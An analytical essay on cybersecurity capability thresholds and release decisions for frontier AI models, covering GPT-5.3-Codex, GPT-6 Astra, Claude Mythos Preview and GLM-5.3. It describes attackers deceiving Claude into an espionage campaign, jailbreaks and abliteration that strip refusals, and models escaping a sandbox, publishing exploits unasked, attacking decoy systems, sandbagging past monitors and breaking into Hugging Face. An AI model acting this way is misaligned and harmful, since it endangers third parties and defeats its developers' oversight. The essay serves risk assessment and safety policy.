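Treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High can be justified even if the model probably isn't High. Suppose the expense of safeguards and the inconvenience to legitimate users total 1 unit, and the safeguards prevent 50 units of harm if the model is High and none if it isn't. The safeguards are then worth having if the probability that the model is High exceeds 2%. If they prevent only half of that harm, the threshold is 4%. These numbers are invented, but the evidence in February would have justified a probability well above both thresholds. OpenAI also can't undo an attack, but it can later relax safeguards that prove unnecessary.

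The objection is that the label covers very different degrees of evidence. A model with a 5% chance of being High gets the same label as one with an 80% chance, though an 80% chance might justify ending default access for ordinary users. OpenAI's policy used to have Low and Medium levels as well, and *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that having a scale helped people think about how models differ.

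OpenAI used the same words when it treated GPT-5.4 Thinking, which followed in March 2026, as High. On OpenAI's own tests, the new model was slightly weaker than GPT-5.3-Codex, passing 11 of the 15 range scenarios and scoring lower on CVE-Bench. But it solved 5 of the 11 CyScenarioBench challenges, which involve long attacks and on which GPT-5.3-Codex had scored zero. That zero had been the best reason to doubt the High label, yet the label was the same after this large improvement. Unless OpenAI had lowered the CVE-Bench cut-off, the new model's score must have fallen within the same narrow gap between 87% and 90%.

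People also tend to drop the qualification when they repeat the label. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was "treating" the model as High, and in the launch post that it "classified" the model that way. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the model "hits 'high'". Goldman took this to mean that OpenAI believed the model could meaningfully enable real-world harm, which is a stronger claim than the one in the card.

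OpenAI could keep treating models as High as a precaution but report more information: its estimate of the probability that a model is High, the cut-offs, and the number of successful trials in each scenario. It would also need a test that could confirm High, such as a cyber range with active defenders. In March it used the same three tests and 15 scenarios, so another set of passes could only lead it to conclude again that it "cannot rule out" High.

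## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, with similar exploit scores and different releases

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) summarises a year of testing across four model releases. In March 2025, almost a year before OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, Anthropic saw "early warning" signs in cybersecurity but concluded that its models did not yet substantially raise risks to national security. About a year later, it considered Claude Mythos Preview too capable for a general release. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that built exploits about as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests.

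### The March 2025 judgement and the GTG-1002 campaign

The March judgement was based on fast progress and some clear failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the Cybench puzzles within five attempts, compared with about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. The newer model still had trouble finding flaws in compiled programs and attacking a network. Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested models on simulated networks of about 50 machines, and no model succeeded by itself. But with a set of tools called Incalmo, Claude could follow simple instructions to replicate an attack much like a known theft of personal data from a credit agency.

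The Incalmo result should have counted for more than the unaided failures, because a serious attacker can build tools too. Anthropic listed human expertise and practical difficulties among the remaining barriers to harm, but did not state how much help from tools or people its threshold allowed for.

Six months later, Anthropic detected an attacker who supplied both. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the GTG-1002 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical jobs, so that each looked legitimate. They also told Claude they worked for security firms doing authorised tests.

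| Part of the campaign | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Very little | Chose the targets, built the framework and deceived the model |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and services, several targets at a time | Gave the initial instructions |
| Breaking in (one example) | Found a flaw, then wrote, tested and used an exploit, in 1 to 4 hours | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack, in 2 to 10 minutes |
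| Moving further in | Collected passwords and tested where they worked | Approved their use on sensitive systems |
| Stealing data (one example) | Searched a database and sorted its contents by value, in 2 to 6 hours | Approved what to take, in 5 to 20 minutes |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the pace and volume of requests, so the figure measures activity more than skill. A network scanner also sends nearly all the requests in a scan, but that doesn't mean it did most of the attack. The times in the table are more informative. If the model can work for four hours on ten minutes of human attention, one operator can supervise about 24 such jobs at once.

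The number was probably lower in practice, because the attackers had to check Claude's findings, some of which were false. They mostly used ordinary open-source security tools, and the new part was the software that coordinated them.

The campaign undermines the reasoning behind the March judgement, though it doesn't directly refute the judgement itself. At least one newer Claude model had come out by September, and Anthropic does not state which version the attackers used. A state-sponsored group might also have broken into the same organisations without AI, though perhaps more slowly. But Anthropic had treated failure to attack a network alone as reassuring, and these attackers only needed a model that could do many moderately difficult jobs in parallel while people made the important decisions. Anthropic came to a similar view after studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse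 between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. That sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught, so the most careful attackers may be missing.

### What Anthropic measured once benchmarks were saturated

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model solved all 35 Cybench puzzles it attempted, in each of ten trials. By April 2026, Anthropic considered the benchmark no longer informative and had turned to tests on real software.

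It first used CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks about known flaws in open-source software. The model receives a general description of a flaw and has to find and trigger it. Mythos Preview succeeded in 83% of the tasks, with one attempt at each, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 67%. This is real progress, but an attacker looking for a new flaw doesn't start with a description of it.

Anthropic also built a test from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and Mozilla had fixed in Firefox 148. Each model received 50 categories of crashes and had to turn one of them into an exploit that ran its own code, with five trials per category, or 250 in total. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably.

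Almost every success in the 250 trials used the same two flaws, so Anthropic removed the crashes that came from those two and ran the test again. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In total it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. The number of distinct flaws is a better summary than the success rate, because a model that exploits one flaw 200 times has shown only one ability. The test left out the browser's sandbox, so even a full success would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

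Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, with little human steering, found zero-days in major operating systems and browsers and turned many of them into working exploits. This was the most alarming evidence about the model, though it did not come with a score. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's ability to develop exploits worried Anthropic most and was a primary reason for the limited release. The model could turn a flaw into a building block for an attack, then combine several blocks into a complete attack.

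Zero-days in real software are strong evidence because the model can't have memorised them. But like other expert-led findings, they are hard to compare between models, which makes it hard to base a release rule on them. There was also some evidence of limits to the model's ability. Outside testers reported that it failed to find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic treated all the outside results as lower bounds because a larger token budget would probably have improved them.

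### A restriction that the policy did not require

In a footnote to the card, Anthropic explains that its decision to withhold the model from general release "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The card's assessment under the policy covers chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk in these areas remained low, and it covered cyberattacks in a separate section.

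Anthropic therefore restricted Claude Mythos Preview more tightly than OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.3-Codex, although no threshold required it to. Acting without a threshold let Anthropic respond to evidence that the designers of existing tests had not anticipated. But a company can also lift a voluntary restriction whenever it chooses. The card doesn't specify a result that would have made a general release acceptable, so outsiders can't predict the next decision or check whether it is consistent with this one.

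The access itself followed a clear plan. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, present Project Glasswing as the response to the model's skill at security work. Through this programme, Anthropic gave the model to companies and open-source groups that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity. The aim was to let them find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic monitored three kinds of use:

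- prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms, which almost never have an innocent purpose;
- high-risk dual uses, such as exploit development, which can be legitimate but could do serious damage;
- ordinary dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities.

It did not block any of them automatically, because the partners needed these abilities for defence. It vetted the users instead of relying on the model to refuse requests, which makes sense for a small group but would not work for millions of customers. For a model on general release, it planned to block the first kind and much of the second.

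Vetting also did not remove the risk of the model taking unauthorised actions inside Anthropic, where staff had used an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both, and then published details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic had held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use, its first such review.

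The general restriction was temporary. Anthropic later released models of this class in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has safeguards that stop it from doing certain high-risk cyber work. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users.

### Whether smaller models could have found the same flaws

AISLE, a security firm that builds its own AI tools, argued that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than Anthropic had suggested. It reported that small open-weight models detected the same flaws Anthropic had showcased. If AISLE is right, withholding Mythos Preview kept little capability from attackers.

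But recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding it unaided. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. A small model recognises the flaw 90% of the time when it sees that function, but it also wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of the sound ones. The model would do very well in a test on the flawed function alone. If it searched the whole program, it would produce about 500 false reports along with the real one, and someone would have to check them all. A fair comparison would give small models the whole program and count their false reports.

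That reply weakens AISLE's objection but doesn't fully answer it. A firm can build software that narrows the search and tests each report automatically, and a cheap model might then be good enough. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that AISLE claimed in June that its own system already outperformed Mythos in several tests. This is a company's claim about its own product, and it concerns a complete system rather than a small model working alone. It still matters for marginal risk because attackers can build such systems too.

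The objection also doesn't address Anthropic's main reason. Cheng and colleagues were most worried about complete exploits, and detecting a flaw doesn't show that a model can write one. Epoch AI, a research institute, likewise treats discovering flaws and exploiting them as separate questions in its review of the evidence on Mythos. Epoch also mentions another sceptical argument, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its launch. This is some evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but only weak evidence that a general release of Mythos Preview would have been harmless. GPT-5.5 is a different model with different safeguards, so it may have been less useful to attackers, and many attacks take months to come to light.

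### GLM-5.3 and a difference of six exploits

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, trained GLM-5.3 in controlled environments specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At first, only selected security partners could use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model's parameters after two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners.

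By Z.ai's own account, GLM-5.3 could find described flaws as well as the best closed models but was clearly worse at exploiting them, so the comparison depends heavily on the choice of test. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives GLM-5.3 84.5% on CyberGym and Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, 83.8%. With 1,507 tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points, so a 0.7-point lead is too small to show that either model is better. Mythos 5 was far ahead on tests of exploit development. It scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3, and completed 247 tasks in a six-hour test on ExploitGym, compared with 130 for GLM-5.3.

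Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that GLM-5.3 also has a strong ability to build complete exploits by itself. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

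Mythos Preview succeeded in 13.7% of attempts and GLM-5.3 in 12.2%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If all attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410), or about 2.3 points. A rough 95% interval for Mythos Preview's advantage runs from −3 to +6 points. The data are compatible with GLM-5.3 being slightly better, or with Mythos Preview succeeding around one and a half times as often.

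Even this interval is too narrow if many of the attempts targeted the same flaws. Suppose each model made its 410 attempts as ten at each of 41 flaws, and either always or never succeeded on a given flaw. The test would contain 41 independent results per model instead of 410, and the interval would widen to about −13 to +16 points. If both models also tended to succeed on the same flaws, comparing them flaw by flaw would narrow the interval again, but that requires the results for each flaw. The two scores can fairly be called similar, but nobody has shown that the models are equally capable.

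Anthropic's 12.2% and Z.ai's 54.4% for the same model on the same benchmark probably measure different things. In its assessment of Kimi K3, another open-weight model, CAISI breaks ExploitBench results down by milestones on the way to a working exploit. A score that gives credit for each milestone would be much higher than the share of attempts that reach the end. Anthropic's figure is more relevant to an attacker working alone, and Z.ai's may be more relevant to a skilled attacker who can finish a partial exploit.

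*Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Tom's Hardware) reports a second comparison, on an internal Anthropic benchmark that tests whether a model can take control of a running program.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, as reported by each developer | 83% | 84.5% |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench, tested by Anthropic | 56 of 410 (13.7%) | 50 of 410 (12.2%) |
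| Anthropic's internal exploit benchmark | 6% | 4% |
| First users | Selected maintainers of important software | Selected security partners |
| General release | No | Yes, after two weeks |

GLM-5.3 took full control in 4 of 100 randomly selected tasks. GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never did. Comparing GLM-5.3 with just one of these models would give only weak evidence that it is better, since two equally good models would produce a gap this large in GLM-5.3's favour about 6% of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation when all four of the other models scored zero.

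GLM-5.3's results were more striking when it worked with people. In one session with researchers, it found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about two known browser flaws to combine them into an exploit. This took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. The model worked 24 minutes for each minute of human attention, the same ratio as in the slowest version of the GTG-1002 break-in. These two flaws were already public, but *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that much real harm comes from such flaws. Many systems stay unpatched for some time after a fix is released, and attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw.

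Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it gains if customers and governments see open ones as dangerous. That is a reason to want the raw results, but it isn't enough to dismiss the findings. Reporting that a rival has caught up is also unflattering to Anthropic, and Fasano and colleagues cite a separate assessment of 17 September in which CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Irregular also tested the model later, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it succeeded in multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions. Evaluators would have to read its attempts before trusting a score, much as Google DeepMind did when Gemini 3 Pro found shortcuts.

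### A release that nobody can recall

According to an August 2026 news report by Baptista and Chen, Z.ai uses systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and has trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, which a few closed-model companies would otherwise control. This is a serious argument, because Project Glasswing served selected organisations and probably left out many maintainers of widely used software. Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had identified in 269 open-source projects.

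However, users could bypass or remove GLM-5.3's safeguards. As released, the model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models. In Anthropic's tests, a deceptive prompt got past the refusals 64% of the time, and writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it did so 92% of the time. Anthropic also used abliteration, which alters a model's parameters to remove its tendency to refuse. The altered GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests and could still do most of its normal work. Fasano and colleagues report that the attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic ran that comparison on its own product, but nobody outside the company can alter Claude's parameters, so the difference in access is real.

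An open-weight developer should therefore judge the model as if it had no safeguards. OpenAI could treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High and still release it because the company could monitor and restrict accounts. A developer whose open-weight model reaches a similar capability threshold has to decide whether to publish it at all.

Developers can't recall an open-weight model, which is a reason to set the threshold lower still. Suppose a release brings 10 units of benefit over two years, and a dangerous model causes 5 units of harm in every month that attackers can use it. The developer of a closed model notices the harm and withdraws the model after a month. If a withdrawn model brings no benefit, release is worthwhile when 10 × (1 − p) exceeds 5p, where p is the probability that the model is dangerous. This means p must be below about 67%. With an open-weight model, the harm continues for all 24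 months and adds up to 120 units. Release is then worthwhile only when 10 exceeds 120p, so p must be below about 8%.

These numbers are invented, and the real difference could be smaller. Defenders would fix some flaws during the two years, and a closed developer might not notice the harm within a month. Running GLM-5.3 also takes a lot of computing power. The $20.40 figure for the exploit is based on Z.ai's prices for access over the internet, where the company can still monitor requests. An attacker who wants privacy has to rent or own suitable hardware, which is an obstacle for a novice but hardly one for a criminal group.

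### What a restriction gains and how the next model's risk changes

Withholding a closed model can delay attackers only until a comparable open one appears. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the closed frontier in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The seven-month figure comes from long attacks, on which GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of the newer Opus 4.6. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which fits AISI's estimate, but this comparison relies mainly on exploit tests and may understate the gap on long attacks.

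Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing partners used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The discoveries help only after maintainers fix the flaws and users install the fixes, so a few months may not be enough for systems that people update slowly. If the lag keeps shrinking, each restriction will give defenders less time than the one before.

Once an open model is available, releasing another model of similar ability adds less risk. An attacker who already runs an altered copy of GLM-5.3 gains little from a second model that builds exploits at the same rate. The case for withholding Mythos Preview was therefore stronger in April than it would have been in September. An existing closed model does much less to reduce the risk that an open release adds. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, stronger closed models already existed, but attackers could use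 them only through accounts that the developers monitored and could shut down. The open release gave attackers a model they could run without those controls.

Marginal-risk reasoning can also justify a series of releases whose combined effect nobody would have accepted in a single release. If each developer may release a model that adds up to 5% to the harm attackers can do with the best model already available, ten releases can increase that harm by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) without anyone breaking the rule. To account for this increase, a developer who relies on marginal risk would have to compare the new model with those available at a fixed earlier date, as well as with its latest competitor.

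## GPT-6 Astra, the first model rated Critical

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached Critical, the higher of the two cybersecurity thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. It had released GPT-5.3-Codex with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold, High. OpenAI concluded that Astra did have the dangerous capability, and justified releasing it by arguing that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, an argument Z.ai could not have made for GLM-5.3.

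### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels".
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

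OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, treats Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, but gave no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Astra had reached critical hacking abilities, a stronger claim than OpenAI had made by then.

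On 1 September, OpenAI claimed that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold, citing further tests (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The company had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release, so the firmer finding changed little about how it handled the model. But OpenAI could no longer defend a release by saying that the model might be weaker than feared.

OpenAI does not specify which condition Astra met. Its plain-language summary follows the first condition, describing a model that can exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That wording is slightly weaker than "without human intervention", because it allows a person to step in occasionally.

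### Perfect scores and contamination

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company retired its CTFs and CVE-Bench, two of the three tests it had used to judge GPT-5.3-Codex, because models had saturated them. Most of the replacements test whether a model can find flaws or turn them into exploits. The scores below come from the card and the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
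|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known browser-engine flaws; partial credit, best of five attempts | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 recent browser-engine flaws; success means running the attacker's code | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in various software; no partial credit | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in browser engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
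| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function, without source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 software components like those OpenAI uses to isolate its models | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is less impressive than it looks. For each flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw, the fix, and debugging tools. A grader checks for 16 signs of progress, the last of which is the ability to run any code, and the model earns full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts gets that far. A model that succeeded in half of its attempts would have a 97% chance of earning full credit for each flaw and a 27% chance of earning it for all 41. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that the test doesn't measure whether a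 model can independently find a way into a fully deployed browser.

OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that Astra had seen the flaws or closely related material in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it was given, then recalled a 2024 flaw and used that to run its own code. ExploitGym would not have counted this as a success, because it uses a second model to check that the exploit relied on the intended flaw.

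Recalling an old flaw is still useful to an attacker whose target hasn't installed the fix. A contaminated score is therefore still relevant to harm, but it is weaker evidence about zero-days.

To avoid this problem, OpenAI collected 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. The fall from 100% to 39% doesn't measure contamination alone, because the new set gives no partial credit and requires attacks on official Chrome releases. Some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Astra's sevenfold lead over Sol is also misleading, because a footnote from OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% to a limit of 300 turns and reports 11.5% when Sol ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is a little over three times that higher figure. Even if the 20 flaws are treated as only 20 independent results for each model, the gap is about two standard errors, so the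 improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

During this test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. These are better evidence for a Critical rating than the perfect score, because Astra could not have learned them from public write-ups. Sandbox Bench is informative for the same reason, since all but one of its flaws were zero-days. But OpenAI's real systems have further layers of protection behind the components that Astra broke.

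Astra's cyber scores rose, but OpenAI gives no cut-off for any of these tests, so readers can't tell which score would have been enough for Critical. The same card does give cut-offs for biology. On one biology test, for example, the provisional warning level was 0.600 and Astra scored 0.528.

### A browser, an operating system and the word "many"

The most direct evidence comes from attacks on real products. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, the experts could only supervise for safety and check the results. Researchers who look for flaws with an AI model usually also suggest where to look and stop the model from pursuing dead ends. Astra received a goal, the target's source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, additional instances of the model that work on parts of the task.

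After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The second success matters more because the first was against a weaker target. The experts intervened between the two, but only to tell the model what to attack, and they gave it no guidance on how to do so.

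Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. The September announcement states that the attack combined several flaws, while the card states that one was enough. In either case, the attack would be a working zero-day exploit.

GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol for security work, illustrates the difference between OpenAI's High and Critical ratings. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* (2026), OpenAI used it to find two V8 zero-days that an attacker could chain together, yet rated it High. The newspaper says the result was an escape from the browser's sandbox, but OpenAI says it was an escape from the "heap sandbox", a barrier inside the JavaScript engine, which would leave the browser's outer sandbox in place. OpenAI's researchers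 also took part in that work, whereas Astra escaped the browser altogether without expert guidance.

The word "many" is the hardest part of the first condition to check. The card describes one browser and one operating system in detail, while the launch page refers to hardened "browsers" and "operating-systems" in the plural. OpenAI does not say how many systems it tested or how many would count as "many".

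Irregular's tests cover more systems, including databases and phones, but not all of the flaws Astra found would allow serious damage. On one up-to-date phone, for example, Astra found a way for an app with read-only access to text messages to change or delete them. OpenAI's card mentions a more serious flaw that let someone without an account read and modify any data in a widely used cloud database.

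Irregular found that Astra did not break any "fully hardened" target, but this is weaker evidence against the Critical rating than it seems, because there were only seven Elite challenges, according to the card. If they were a random sample of such challenges, solving none of them would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with Astra being able to solve up to about 35%. Irregular's environments also had no public internet access, whereas OpenAI gave the model web access. Astra's successes in OpenAI's tests show that it can break at least some hardened systems. Concluding that it can break many is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, since the two successes that OpenAI describes in detail took less than two days each.

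There is also some evidence for the second condition. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attacks, Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 scenarios and had an average success rate of 59%, compared with 6 scenarios and 27% for Sol. These are constructed scenarios rather than hardened real targets, so AISI's later result on the Zero Energy range is more relevant.

### How a model can fail most of ExploitGym and be Critical

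Astra built about 368 of the 869 exploits in ExploitGym (42%). OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex below High even though it succeeded in 87% of its attempts on CVE-Bench. The tests differ in difficulty, but it matters more that OpenAI wanted to establish something different in each case.

The Critical threshold concerns what a model can do, so a single working zero-day exploit for a hardened browser shows that the model can build one, even if later attempts fail. Because the threshold requires exploits across many systems, OpenAI needs several such demonstrations, but not a high success rate. OpenAI's reading of High, by contrast, required consistency, so every failure counted against a High rating.

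The two kinds of claim also need very different amounts of evidence. One success in one attempt shows that something is possible, but at 95% confidence it shows only that the success rate is above 5%. To establish a rate above 90% with the same confidence, a tester would need 29 successes in a row. A few expert-led tests can therefore support a Critical rating without showing that the model is reliable.

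ExploitGym also gives the model a known flaw and an input that triggers it, so even a score of 100% would not show that the model can find zero-days. The score is more useful for comparing models. If the challenges are independent, Astra's lead of 12 percentage points is about five times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

Whether a few successes should be enough depends on the attack. They are enough for an attacker who can keep trying to build a browser exploit in private and then use it against many victims. The second Critical condition doesn't mention reliability either, so a model could meet it with one success in a hundred attempts. But such a model would be of little use against a network where a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

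Whether a model meets a "can do" threshold depends on how hard the developer tries. If a model has a 1% chance of breaking a given browser in each attempt, a developer would probably rate it below Critical after 10 attempts but Critical after 300. OpenAI reports how long Astra's successes took, but not how many attempts Astra made or how many targets it failed to exploit. The threshold would be easier to apply consistently if it limited the effort allowed, for example by requiring a working exploit within a week of computing on a stated number of machines.

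OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught by its monitors when testers told it to. A model might hide an ability this way, so the result casts doubt on future claims that a model is below Critical. It doesn't weaken the finding that Astra reached Critical, because a model can't fake a working exploit.

### Why OpenAI could still release it

OpenAI's policy allows it to release a Critical model if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra was dangerous without safeguards, the release decision depended on what users could get the model to do with safeguards in place, and on what the model might do by itself. The Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient, using an internal report that is summarised in the system card.

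OpenAI considered three kinds of catastrophe: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. OpenAI relies on refusals, classifiers and account bans to prevent them, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex, but some classifiers now also monitor the model's internal activity.

Access depends on who the user is. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and the more permissive Daybreak Red. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write exploits that demonstrate a flaw with its default safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks like those security teams carry out on their own organisations, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The safeguards therefore depend heavily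 on vetting, and an attacker who steals or fraudulently obtains a Blue account avoids most of the refusals. OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model and requires individual users of Blue to turn on stronger account security. Blue still has limits, and Astra completed only 3.5% of requests under it in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

The most quoted safeguard result is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59.0% for Sol (53.9% to 64.1%). Chance does not explain the gap, but the comparison favours Astra because OpenAI used automated attackers to write the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which reduces the risk that Astra had only learned to recognise one style of attack.

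The refusal rate also doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed. OpenAI tested the model without its classifiers, which should stop some of the requests the model doesn't refuse. But an attacker can also try again. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten prompts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, so the 59% is only an illustration.

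The rate also doesn't measure how much harm a successful jailbreak would do. Sol failed to refuse 41% of these prompts and Astra 8.5%, about a fifth as many. If each success with Astra were five times as useful to an attacker as one with Sol, Astra's better refusals would only cancel out its greater capability. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much more useful a success with Astra would be.

Tests of the whole system are more relevant. Four private organisations searched for jailbreaks, with feedback on which safeguard had blocked them, and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it added protections against them. This is a better result than for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose safeguards AISI had defeated in about 10 hours, and it supports the claim that Astra is harder to jailbreak. But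 OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will always exist, and it doesn't state how much remaining risk it considers acceptable.

### What the Hugging Face break-in implies about Sol's rating

The other way a model can cause harm is by attacking without being asked. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been working on ExploitGym. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays a report by the news site CyberScoop, states that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were involved. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had rated Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, as High.

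The incident could mean that OpenAI had underestimated Sol's capability. A successful attack on another company is compatible with a High rating, which covers automated operations against reasonably hardened targets. But if Hugging Face's systems were hardened and the agents' strategy was novel, the attack also seems to meet the second Critical condition. The agents had less direction than that condition allows, since nobody had given them the goal of breaking into the company. In its post of 7 August, OpenAI repeated that Sol was High without discussing how the incident affected the rating. High is still a plausible rating, but OpenAI should have explained why it kept it.

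The clearest error was about behaviour. OpenAI later gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added a honeypot, a decoy that tempts the model to attack the surrounding system instead of solving the task. OpenAI reports that Sol, without production safeguards, went after the decoy in 56% of tests. The launch page gives 48.2%, and an updated version of the test in the card's appendix gives 59.6%. A model that attacks off-limits systems in about half of such tests is a serious danger to its own developer. This behaviour doesn't affect Sol's capability rating, because the thresholds describe only what a model can do, not how it tends to behave.

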